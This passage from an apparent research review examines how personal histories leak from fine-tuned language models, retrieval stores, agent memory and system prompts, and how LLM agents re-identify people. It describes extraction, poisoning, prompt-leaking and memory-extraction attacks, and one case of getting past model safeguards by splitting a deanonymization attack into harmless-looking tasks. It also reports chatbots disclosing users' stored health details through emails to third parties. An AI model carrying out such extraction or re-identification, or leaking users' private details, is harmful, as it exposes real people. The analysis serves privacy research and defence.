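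COVA, short for coverage-aware decoding, extends all its partial answers before discarding any, and lets the pool grow larger than standard methods do. It checks that each finished answer has the right form, such as a valid date. Adding tokens can only lower an answer's total probability, so the search can stop once no unfinished answer is more probable than the least probable finished one on the list.

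The search alone tends to favour common answers. Asked where anyone lives, a model will give big cities a high probability. COVA therefore compares two prompts, a targeted one that contains what the attacker knows about the person and a generic one such as "The date of birth is". For a candidate answer C,

score(C) = log₂ p(C | targeted prompt) − log₂ p(C | generic prompt)

Suppose the target lives in Fargo, and the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

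| Candidate | Targeted prompt | Generic prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4% | 5% | −0.32 |
| Houston | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Fargo | 1% | 0.1% | 3.32 |

Probability alone ranks Chicago first and Fargo last. Adding the person's name makes Chicago slightly less probable and Fargo ten times more probable, so the score reverses the order. This adjustment replaces DDE's comparison with a base model.

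The score is unreliable for answers with very low probabilities. A village whose probability rose from 0.0001% to 0.002% would score 4.32 and rank above Fargo, though the change might be noise. COVA re-ranks only the ten most probable cities or the 20 most probable dates, which keeps most such candidates out. It does not re-rank email addresses, because they depend so heavily on the name that a generic prompt gives no useful comparison.

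Re-ordering the first ten cities cannot change which cities are in the top 25 or 50, so COVA's advantage on those longer lists comes entirely from its search. Given only a name, COVA included the right city in its top 50 answers in 15.7% of attempts, compared with 8.6% for the better of two standard methods. For the top five, where re-ranking can help, the figures were 2.5% and 1.3%.

#### What the attacker's knowledge adds

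For the medical conversations, the next table gives the percentage of cases in which the correct answer was among the top 50.

| What the attacker knows besides the name | City, before fine-tuning | City, after | Email address, after | Date of birth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 0.2 |
| Background | 12.4 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 1.5 |
| Keywords | 12.2 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 0.4 |
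| Summary | 12.1 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 0.4 |
| Format of the data only | 7.6 | 22.3 | 21.1 | 0.2 |
| Record without identifiers | 8.0 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 2.6 |

In Furukawa and Oprea's results for cities and email addresses, an attacker who knew only the format of the data did about as well as one who held the person's own record, and better than one with a summary of the person's problem. This seems somewhat at odds with their emphasis on how partial knowledge about a person helps the attacker. A prompt that resembled the training data helped most. This kind of knowledge is easy to get, since anyone who has used a service has a fair idea of what its conversations look like. Facts about the person made more difference for dates of birth, because knowing someone's age narrows down the year, but the attack rarely recovered those dates.

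A list of 50 possible addresses is of limited use unless the attacker can check them. With only a name and five guesses, an attacker could recover 4.6% of email addresses from the fine-tuned model, compared with 2.5% from the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning exposed about two more people in every hundred.

Raw success rates can be misleading. Given only a name, COVA placed the right city in its top 50 for 36% of people in the legal conversations, more than twice the medical rate. But the untuned model did so for 30%, because the people in the legal data lived in fewer, more predictable places. Furukawa and Oprea had already excluded New York and Los Angeles, which the untuned model predicted for nearly everyone.

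Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the person's problem and five guesses, fine-tuning changed the recovery rate for email addresses by −0.6 percentage points in a model with 3 billion weights, +4.8 points at 7 billion and +13.8 points at 14 billion. Unlike in the Enron experiment, how often a detail was repeated had no consistent effect. Each detail appeared fewer than ten times, and the attacker had to connect it to the right person, which may depend on more than how often the detail appears.

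The attack also worked on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Furukawa and Oprea used Google's service to fine-tune Gemini-2.5-Flash for five passes over the training data. The service reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so they had to leave out the re-ranking. With only a name and 50 guesses, the attack still recovered 8.1% of cities, up from 2.9% before fine-tuning, and 13.2% of email addresses, up from 5.5%.

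### A copy of the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can see every probability it assigns, query it without limit or supervision, and train it further. In federated fine-tuning, every participant has a copy of the weights. Organizations such as hospitals or courts each train a shared model on their own records and exchange only the changes to the weights, which a central server averages. The records stay with each organization, but any information from them that the weights store is shared.

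In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five participants fine-tuning models on Chinese legal documents with LoRA. One participant followed the rules but tried to recover personal details from another's records. Its prompts were the passages that preceded names, addresses and birthdays in its own documents, on the theory that similar wording would draw out similar details. With about 71,000 prompts, it recovered between 20% and 31% of the 8,870 details that only the other participant held. With about 3 million prompts and some further training of its own copy of the model, it recovered 56.6%.

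The attack was untargeted, and a detail counted as recovered if any output began with it. One run with the smaller set of prompts used more than a million queries, and about one in 500 produced a new hit. With that many attempts, a common name or an ordinary birthday can turn up by chance.

The headline figure is much less alarming when compared with the results for the untuned models. The attack recovered 2,568 details from Baichuan2-7B after fine-tuning and 2,566 before it, and 2,483 and 2,319 from Qwen1-8B. For Baichuan2, the number of details recovered only before fine-tuning was almost exactly the same as the number recovered only after it, which is what chance variation between two runs would produce. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the hundreds of details recovered only after fine-tuning as evidence of memorization. Replacing the known personal details with asterisks and training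 again barely changed the result for Qwen1-8B (2,017 details instead of 2,034).

Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to public court documents in the models' original training data, and partly to details that they had not labeled. They also tested two models that had not been pretrained on Chinese legal documents and recovered 23% and 26% of the details. Those rates include whatever the models could have guessed before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a participant can use a shared model to produce real people's details, but provides little evidence that the model learned those details from the shared fine-tuning.

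#### Filling in a redacted record

Diffusion language models produce text by filling in gaps over several steps, using the words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) considers an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps from a leak or a court-ordered release. The model was trained on the unredacted text, so the attacker replaces the redactions with gaps and has the model fill them in.

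Wang and Asokan fine-tuned two such models for five passes on 10,000 Enron emails. These are the percentages of redacted details that the models restored exactly:

| Model | Email addresses, before → after fine-tuning | Phone numbers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 1.4 → 40.5 | 0.3 → 28.9 |
| Dream-7B | 2.1 → 10.8 | 0.1 → 35.8 |

The untuned models recover almost none of these details, so the details almost certainly came from fine-tuning. The attack also works on Llama-2-7B, which is an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. After fine-tuning on the same emails, it produced 36% of the email addresses when the attacker supplied only the text before each one, and about 50% when the attacker generated 16 candidates and kept the one that best fitted the text after the gap. A redacted copy of the emails therefore helps an attacker against either type of model.

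Wang and Asokan then trained one of the diffusion models further on unrelated instructions, as a developer might before release. Afterwards they recovered fewer email addresses, but in most tests they recovered about as many phone numbers as before, or slightly more. Later training therefore can't be relied on to erase earlier records.

With diffusion models, an attacker can also start from a reply and recover the message that prompted it. For short exchanges, the two models reproduced 3.4% and 1.8% of the original messages word for word. A company that published its chatbot's replies but kept users' messages private would not fully protect those messages if the model had been trained on both.

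#### Photographs

Image generators similarly turn noise into a picture step by step. According to Wang and Asokan, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that generators such as Stable Diffusion memorize individual training images and can regenerate them. They also found that the model restored a partly blanked-out picture more faithfully if the picture had been in the training data.

People commonly personalize image generators by fine-tuning them on a few photographs of one person. Each photograph makes up a large share of the training data, and the model may process it hundreds of times. Both conditions favour memorization. The findings on Stable Diffusion concern models trained on enormous datasets, so they don't measure how often photographs can be recovered from personalized models.

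Personalized generators also differ in what counts as a leak. They are supposed to reproduce the person's face, so anyone who can use one already has the likeness. Extracting an original photograph would also reveal whatever else was in it, such as a bedroom, a school uniform, a child standing nearby or a state of undress. For someone who agreed to a synthetic portrait, that may be a more serious disclosure than the likeness.

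### A hand in the training

Companies often fine-tune models on conversations with users, so a user can influence the training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, by the same two researchers as COVA, describes an attack in which a user contributes ordinary-looking questions and answers. Each question also appears in a second exchange, as the answer to a request for a question on its topic. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including questions from other users.

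The attacker added 100 of these poisoned examples to 5,040 genuine ones. The share of other people's mathematics questions that a 14-billion-weight Qwen model reproduced almost word for word then rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. Fifty poisoned examples worked just as well. On a second dataset, the share rose more than fourfold for one model but barely changed for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, going from 1.2% to 1.3%. More queries increased the share reproduced, to 19% in one case. The poisoned examples look harmless, and the best filter the researchers tried caught only 39% of them.

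In a weaker version of the attack, the attacker can only chat with the company's existing model, which writes the replies that enter the training data. The 14-billion-weight model then leaked 3.5% of the mathematics questions. This version seems closer to how a mental-health company would collect data, but it assumes less control than an attacker would have over a simulator. A simulator is trained to produce users' messages instead of replies, so an attacker who signs up as a user writes training text directly. The attacker would still need some way to query the finished simulator.

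The attack also relied on predictable topics. Mathematics divides neatly into subjects such as linear algebra, and the training data consisted of self-contained questions. A therapy-like message, by contrast, often makes sense only as a reply to the one before it. An attacker could ask for messages about divorce or panic attacks, but it is unknown how many real ones the model would return.

### How far the results apply to person simulators

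None of these experiments attacked a person simulator. The models they tested also differ from a simulator such as DIAL in ways that could make extracting data from the simulator either easier or harder.

DIAL's simulator made a single pass over the sessions, which suggests less leakage than in the main COVA experiment and the infilling study, which used five passes, or the poisoning study, which used three. DIAL also trained only an adapter, which may reduce leakage further, whereas COVA and DDE targeted models in which all the weights had changed. But the Enron phone numbers were also extracted from adapters, so using one does not guarantee protection.

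DIAL has 70 billion weights, while the largest openly available model in these experiments had 14 billion. Leakage in the COVA experiment grew steeply with size, which suggests that DIAL would leak more than those models. Al Sahili and colleagues saw the same pattern in models without fine-tuning. Given 50 tokens of a training passage, a model with 125 million weights reproduced the next 50 exactly in 20% of cases, and one with 6 billion did so in 71%. The benchmark was designed to be fairly easy, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

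Removing identifiers changes what an attacker could find. COVA starts from a name and looks for an address or a date. Slingshot's scripts removed names and email addresses before training, so searching from a name would find nothing unless the scripts had missed it. The infilling attack also fails, because it needs a model trained on the unredacted text. A de-identified history still contains the substance of the conversations, such as an affair, a diagnosis or a plan to leave a spouse.

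These experiments measured very little of that kind of leakage, largely because a test for exact wording misses the same disclosure in different words, as with the drug in Savine's case report. Hu and colleagues recovered no medication records, and they explain that their test counted only exact matches, which are rare in long free text. Low rates on such tests are weak evidence that sensitive stories are safe.

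The most plausible attacker on a de-identified simulator may be someone who already knows the represented person. A former partner could describe the person's age, job and family situation in the format of a user profile, without giving a name, and see what the simulator generates. They could recognize a true detail among 50 candidates. They would also be likely to read too much into invented details, since a simulator produces plausible disclosures whether or not they are true.

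Access is the main obstacle to that attack. A company that uses a simulator for testing has no need to release it to the public, and outsiders without access cannot run any of these attacks. The people who could run them are employees, contractors, research partners, thieves and any later owner of the company. Most of them would have the weights, so they could compute all the token probabilities. The assumption that an attacker can see these probabilities is realistic for this group, although it looks generous for a public chatbot.

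An attacker extracting data from a private adapter trained on one person's messages doesn't have to connect a detail to the right individual. Almost everything personal in the adapter concerns its owner or the people they wrote about, so even an untargeted attack works as a targeted one. If the owner shares the adapter so that others can chat with their twin, those people can at least see its text output, and text output alone was enough to recover the Enron phone numbers.

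## Leaks from a history held in the prompt or memory

A simulator conditioned on a person's history can disclose that history even if its weights never stored it. It can copy the records in its input, paraphrase them, or give an answer that depends on them. The text also passes through several computer systems before the simulator replies, so some people can read it without attacking any of them.

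### The path of one request

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that imitated one of the paper's authors in text chats with his friends. Its history was 434,085 messages he had exchanged with 2,949 people on six platforms, including iMessage and Tinder. He had written only 38.9% of them.

On his own computer, he removed the conversations he considered sensitive and replaced senders' names with codes. He uploaded the rest to Google's cloud service, where software cut it into 500-token passages and indexed them by meaning. When a friend sent a message, the system searched the index for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat. It added his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography, then sent everything to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each prompt had about 31,000 tokens, 25,000 of them from old messages.

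| Step | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | The full history | Anyone with access to the device or database |
| Retrieval index | The filtered history, in passages | The operator and the cloud host |
| Prompt | The retrieved passages, the profile and the current chat | The operator |
| Hosted model | The same text as the prompt | The model's provider |
| Reply | Whatever the model repeats or implies | The person chatting |
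| Log | Any saved prompts and replies | Whoever keeps the log |

The system built a new prompt for each reply. In its ten games against a human impersonator, it averaged 14 messages per game, so Google's servers received roughly 350,000 tokens of old messages in each game, many of them repeats. Under Google's terms for paying customers, the company does not use prompts or responses to improve its products, according to Wellyanto and colleagues. That promise limits how Google uses the text but does not specify how long Google keeps it or which employees can open it.

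A developer can avoid this exposure by running a downloadable model on its own machines. DIAL's simulator is based on such a model, but to compare it with others, Zhu and colleagues also gave contexts from real users to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Chat, which run only on outside servers.

A moderator in Wellyanto and colleagues' study watched all 30 games for leaks of other people's data, such as a friend's name, and saw none. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary conversation, though the true rate could still be as high as about 10% of games. The result is little evidence about attacks, because nobody was trying to extract data and the friends were discussing topics such as how to rescue an elephant from a roof.

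### Recovering stored records

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attack on a retrieval store usually has two parts. One part steers the search towards the records the attacker wants, and the other tells the model to reproduce them. For example, an attacker might mention panic attacks so that the search returns passages about them, then ask the model to repeat everything in its input.

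*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this approach on two agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. One answered clinicians' questions about health records and the other shopped online. Each kept 200 earlier queries and put the three or four most similar to the new query into its prompt as examples. The attacker claimed to have lost the example queries and asked for them in a form the agent could produce. The shopping agent could only operate a website, so the attacker told it to type the queries into the shop's search box.

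With 30 attack prompts, the attacker recovered 50 of the 200 health queries and 26 of the 200 shopping queries. The searches had brought only 55 different health queries and 27 different shopping queries into the agents' prompts, so the agents disclosed nearly everything that reached the model. The rest were protected because each search returned so few records. Retrieving more records per search increased the number extracted, and Wellyanto's simulator retrieved 50 passages for every reply.

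When the health agent matched queries by meaning instead of spelling, the number the attacker recovered fell from 50 to 20. A larger memory leaked more queries but a smaller share of them. With matching by spelling, the attacker recovered 31 health queries from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500.

These agents pooled all users' queries in one memory. Deployed systems typically keep each user's memory separate, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), which considers an attacker who gets around this by supplying a tool that the agent uses. Separation protects a chatbot's users from one another, but it gives less protection to someone with a digital twin, because the product is designed to let other people query that person's history.

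In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) describe earlier attacks on retrieval stores as having low extraction rates and limited practical effect. They were proposing a stronger attack, so they had some reason to emphasize the earlier ones' weaknesses.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Developers usually place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to extract system prompts from 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, using attack queries already circulating online. They succeeded with 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, or 89%. Because they could not see the real prompts, they asked developers to confirm the results where possible. Otherwise, they counted an extraction as successful only if at least seven of ten attempts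 produced consistent text and two researchers agreed.

About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions to keep the prompt secret. This figure does not show how much such instructions help in general, because outsiders cannot tell how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had them.

Only 4.7% of the leaked prompts contained material from a knowledge base, such as private documents. The figure is low because developers had put little of this material in their prompts, whereas a simulator's prompt consists mostly of private material.

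*Just Ask* (2026), another study of prompt extraction, concludes that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction works less well on longer and more structured prompts, so an attacker might struggle to recover all of a 31,000-token prompt. However, even one recovered message could cause harm.

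### Memory in commercial chatbots

Ordinary chatbots now also build histories of their users. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details chosen to be unusual enough that a model would rarely guess them. The invented users mentioned these details in ordinary conversations without asking the chatbots to remember anything.

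The researchers then deleted the chats but left the long-term memory in place. The chatbots retained between 31% (Claude) and 81% (ChatGPT) of the details. Asking about each detail directly revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory pages that users can inspect, so people who use those pages to decide what to delete may miss many of the retained details.

Next, the researchers deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still disclosed the correct detail in 26.7% of its answers, Copilot in 23.8% and Replika in 13.4%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. These rates are not very stable. In a second set of accounts, where users had pasted in text containing words like "remember", Copilot's rate was 1.9% and Gemini's was 7.9%. Some of the surviving details, such as alcohol use, could be guesses, but ChatGPT also disclosed ulcerative colitis,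 which is unlikely to be one.

Stored details can also leak through the tools a model uses. When Jarin and colleagues prompted Gemini to send emails to a third party, 59 of the 83 details appeared in at least one email, although none had come up in the current conversation. The leaked details included an immigration status and a miscarriage.

### Why secrecy conflicts with imitation

The obvious protection is to instruct the simulator not to reveal sensitive information. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) tested such an instruction on agents that each held a person's private profile and posted on a simulated social network. The instruction reduced the number of posts that leaked private information by 20% for GPT-4o, 24% for GPT-5-mini and 79% for GPT-5. Models newer than GPT-5 may follow it even better.

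*The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found that models disclosed up to 23 percentage points more personal data when the prompt described the recipient as an AI agent rather than a human. This is a concern for twins that deal with other people's agents on their owner's behalf.

Even perfect obedience would leave a problem, because a person simulator is supposed to answer as the represented person would. Suppose the history shows that a woman has an eating disorder, and an acquaintance invites her simulator to a restaurant. A faithful simulator often makes an excuse. The excuse quotes nothing from her records, but it is evidence about her diagnosis:

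odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply | diagnosis) / P(reply | no diagnosis)

Suppose the acquaintance starts with a 5% suspicion, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the simulator declines 60% of invitations with the diagnosis in its history and would decline 20% without it, each refusal triples the odds. After three refusals to different invitations, the odds are 27 to 19, or a probability of 59%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the refusals are independent, which overstates the evidence if she simply dislikes restaurants. A real person would notice this sort of prying, but the acquaintance can restart a simulator after every question and ask hundreds.

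To prevent this, the operator would have to make every reply equally likely with and without the diagnosis. The simulator would then behave as if she did not have it, which would defeat the purpose of a simulator like DIAL. Refusing to discuss food would also suggest that there was something to hide.

Two experiments show this kind of indirect leak. When Jarin and colleagues asked Replika directly for invented users' health details, it disclosed none, but it disclosed them every time they gave it a task that required them. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) condensed the chat histories of 50 invented people into short files that let an agent imitate them. The agents never saw the original chats, yet the best combination of model and method correctly answered 56% of questions about the person's attributes, though some of these answers could have been guesses.

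Rewriting the users' messages to remove personal details and habits of style before making the files helped only partly. It hid people's writing style much better than their personality. With one method of making the files, overall accuracy fell from 54% to 41%, but accuracy on personality fell only from 49% to 47%.

### What people tell an imitation

Anyone who talks to a simulator also gives information to its operator. In Wellyanto's system, each prompt included the current chat, so the friends' messages went to Google along with the old ones. The researchers could watch the chats live. The friends had agreed to take part in a study, but they believed they were talking to people they knew. After the chats, but before the researchers revealed the deception, 14 of the 20 said they had not suspected an AI.

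People tell friends things they would not tell a company. Someone talking to an imitation of a dead parent or a former partner may say even more, and the operator can keep what they say. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, Replika's long-term memory held about 59% of the details users had mentioned in passing. A service that imitates one person can also collect the history it would need to imitate each visitor.

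### Prompts compared with weights

A prompt can expose far more about one person than shared weights can. DIAL's context can hold over a hundred times as much text about a user as the average user's share of the adapter's estimated capacity, and it keeps the text word for word and in order. It is also easier to tell whether a particular record is in a prompt. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that membership inference works very well on examples in a prompt because there are few and each strongly affects the output.

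A leaked prompt usually exposes one person being imitated and the people they wrote about, while a stolen adapter may contain traces of every user in the training data. Theft of the database behind the prompts would be worse than either, but the operator can lock or delete it.

Prompts are also much easier to correct and control than fine-tuned models. An operator can remove a passage from the store so that later prompts will not include it, and can limit which passages the system retrieves for a given listener, whereas everyone who queries a fine-tuned model uses the same weights. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed the processed messages and the index when their study ended, so nobody can run that imitation again. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator warns that erasing a person from a model's weights may require retraining or deleting the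 model. Deleting a stored history works only if the operator also deletes the copies in summaries, indexes and logs, and the audit of commercial chatbots suggests that some operators do not.

Developers who use both an adapter and a prompt can shift some of the risk between them. The bank experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues suggests that keeping identifying details in the prompt may keep them out of the adapter, but this shows them to everyone who handles the prompt. This is probably the better arrangement for someone who may later want to withdraw, provided the operator limits what each prompt contains and deletes it afterwards.

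## Re-identifying people from de-identified histories

A leaked history does less harm if nobody can tell whose it is. Scripts like Slingshot's remove direct identifiers but are much less likely to remove a job, the ages of someone's children or the month of a divorce. Privacy researchers call such details quasi-identifiers, because none of them identifies anyone alone but a few together may fit only one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's classic estimate that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

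### How a few details single someone out

Suppose a history shows that its author lives in a city of 500,000, works as a nurse (1 in 100 residents), has twins (1 in 200) and works nights (1 in 50). These frequencies are invented. If the three details are independent, the expected number of residents who fit all of them is

500,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 0.5

The attacker already knows that the author fits, so re-identification depends on how many other residents do. The expected number of others is also about 0.5, so the chance that there are none is e^−0.5, or about 61%. A fourth independent detail, shared by 1 in 20 people, would raise that chance to about 98%.

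Independence means that having one detail makes the others neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful here, since nurses work nights far more often than most people. If 1 in 5 nurses works nights, the last factor is 1/5 instead of 1/50, and about five residents fit. Details that rarely go together have the opposite effect. If only 1 in 500 nurses shared the third detail, the expected number would fall to 0.05. Multiplying citywide frequencies can therefore give an estimate ten times too low or too high.

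An attacker who finds a unique match still needs a source that links the details to a name, such as a staff page or a social media account. Finding that source used to take skill and time.

### From film ratings to chat logs

The best-known early attack used film ratings. Netflix had released customers' ratings without names for a competition, the Netflix Prize, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a purpose-built algorithm to match some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a similar task with only general instructions in plain language. The agents had to pick one customer's record out of 1,000, using a few of that customer's ratings with the scores and dates slightly altered.

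With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the old algorithm, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, so agents were not always more accurate than the algorithm, but they removed the need for a specialist.

Ko and colleagues also tested the agent on 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. The agent correctly named one person. It used location and affiliation to find a broad set of candidates, then used the person's role and research topic to narrow the set to a specific field. Clues about publications reduced the set to a few people, and the agent identified the person by comparing the timing of events in the chats with public career histories. The group had at most 12 possible users, so the share of people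 identified was higher than the one-in-30 share of conversations. But the researchers had picked these conversations for their privacy relevance, and the person had a public record to search.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail.

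Li first had a language model pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model, with web search, then looked for matching publications, rated its confidence in each one and explained which details matched and which did not. Li repeated the search until no new candidates were rated "very high". Seven interviews had a candidate with that rating, and Li accepted the match for six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got around the models' safeguards by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks.

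Six is 25% of the 24 but only about 5% of the 125 scientists. Finding the publication does not always identify the speaker. A thesis has one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interview reveals the speaker's role. In the seventh case, the search found earlier papers by a largely overlapping group of authors, but the project itself was probably still under review. Such an interview could become identifiable once the paper comes out.

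Being identified could harm participants more than the study's topic suggests, because some had doubted their own technical skills or criticized colleagues, and others had described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

Li contacted Anthropic the day after the release and proposed taking the dataset down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. Its defence is weaker for the general workforce interviews, because a participant could reasonably have taken a line in the interviewer's script, "anything you share won't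 be personally attributed to you", as a promise of anonymity.

Two later studies attacked the same data. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of those names correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, covered all 1,250 interviews and counted a match only if the same person was named in at least three of four runs. Their main attack proposed a name for 72 interviews, but only 42 passed this check. A second method added one more, for a total of 43 (3.4% of the dataset). A single confident answer from such an agent is therefore weak evidence, and a wrong answer attaches a stranger's name to someone else's words. Even the repeated matches are unconfirmed, since the researchers had no list of participants to check against.

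Standard redaction offers limited protection against these searches. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used Presidio, a common tool for removing names and other identifiers, on 53 interviews that an agent had linked to one person or a small group. Depending on the attacking model, 26 to 40 of the 53 remained identifiable. Rewriting the passages that an attacker could use reduced this to between 0 and 7, while keeping roughly three quarters of the information that a researcher might want.

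### Matching accounts at scale

Interviews with scientists are easy targets because science leaves a searchable record. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could also match ordinary online accounts. Their method has four steps:

1. A model summarizes each person's posts into a list of facts and interests.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar people end up close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates.
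3. A stronger model compares these candidates and picks one, or none.
4. A confidence score determines which matches to keep.

Recall is the share of matchable people whom the attack identifies correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. A stricter confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The first row below comes from a separate test, in which an agent searched the web.

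| Task | Precision | Recall | Recall of older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name 338 users of the forum Hacker News | 90% | 67% | not tested |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 99% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier posts to their later ones | 99% | about 33% | near 0% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums | 99% | 2.8% | 0% |

Recall would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide. The researchers needed known matches to check against, so they either took people who had publicly linked their own accounts and removed the links and names, or split one person's posts in two. Longer histories were also easier to match. In the film forums, at 90% precision, the attack identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

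Precision also depends on how many of the people being sought are among the candidates at all:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of records whose owner is among the candidates, and R is recall. W is how often the attack picks the wrong person when the right one is among the candidates, and F is how often it picks someone when the right person is absent. Suppose R is 45% and both W and F are 0.5%. If every owner is among the candidates, precision is 99%. If only 1 in 100 owners is, precision falls to 47%, so just over half of the names the attack gives are wrong. Someone matching mental-health histories to LinkedIn would face this problem, because they would not know which users had a profile there.

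Lermen and colleagues report that a strict threshold for accepting matches gives 90% precision and at least 9% recall on Reddit, even when only 1 in 10,000 records has a match. But they tested about 5,000 records that had no match, and a single false match among them would have ruled out 90% precision when matches are that rare. Finding none is compatible with an underlying false-match rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate and 9% recall, precision would be about 1.5%. The attack may well work when matches are this rare, but the experiment was too small to show it.

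### Traits that a person never stated

Besides linking a record to a name, someone can infer new facts from the record, even without knowing the name. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier research. Someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, mentions the price of bras in a particular size, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer that the writer is a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50, though she stated none of this. Removing identifiers does not prevent such inferences, because they draw on details that are not identifiers.

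A model can also guess some traits from a name alone. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, found that GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 of 50 traits of ordinary EU residents, including gender, hair colour and languages. The model may have inferred these traits without having stored facts about the people, since names are good clues to gender and nationality. Staufer and Morehouse point out that it also got less common traits right, such as blue eyes. This is weak evidence of stored facts, because blue eyes are uncommon worldwide but not in much of Europe.

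Once an attacker has a person's name, an agent can find much more about them. Chen and colleagues gave their profiling agent only the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes for less than $3, and 93% of the facts were correct. With GPT-4o, it found 70 facts in about five minutes, at 92% accuracy. Human experts found 15 facts in 18 minutes and made no mistakes. These accuracy figures measure a form of precision, but recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of what the web reveals about a person.

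In a second group of 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds, the agent found 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. It used one volunteer's posts about cafes and restaurants to infer a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a likely wealth bracket. This profiling could give an attacker the ordinary details needed to recognize the person in a de-identified history, though it is not itself re-identification because it starts from a known person.

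### When the attacker sees only simulated output

A company might keep its users' histories private but publish simulated conversations based on them. An attacker would then see only the real details that remain in the simulated conversations, mixed with invented ones. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) notes that the risk of re-identification from such data can be high or low, depending on how the developer transformed the originals.

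*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested which personal details can be inferred from a conversation. The researchers took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude play each person in a conversation with a supportive chatbot. GPT-5.4 then tried to infer 21 traits from the conversation alone. Its first guess was right for 33% of the traits, and one of its top three guesses was right for 41%.

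The next table shows how often GPT-5.4 found enough evidence to guess a trait, in the simulated conversations and in transcripts of real counselling sessions. Accuracy is known only for the simulated ones, because the real transcripts came without profiles.

| Trait | Guessed from simulated conversations | First guess correct | Guessed from real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 95% | 57.5% |
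| Age | 47% | 87% | 88% |
| Occupation | 45% | 65% | 26% |
| Marital status | 45% | 93% | 56% |
| Sex | 25% | 100% | 86% |
| Region | 0.4% | one case only | 12% |

The simulated users revealed more about their mental health than real clients did, but less about their age, sex and region, so their conversations were sensitive but not especially easy to trace. This may not hold for other simulators. Wang and colleagues told Claude to write briefly and treat personal information as private, and they gave it profiles containing survey answers instead of past conversations. DIAL works from users' own messages, so it may reproduce more of the incidental details that identify people.

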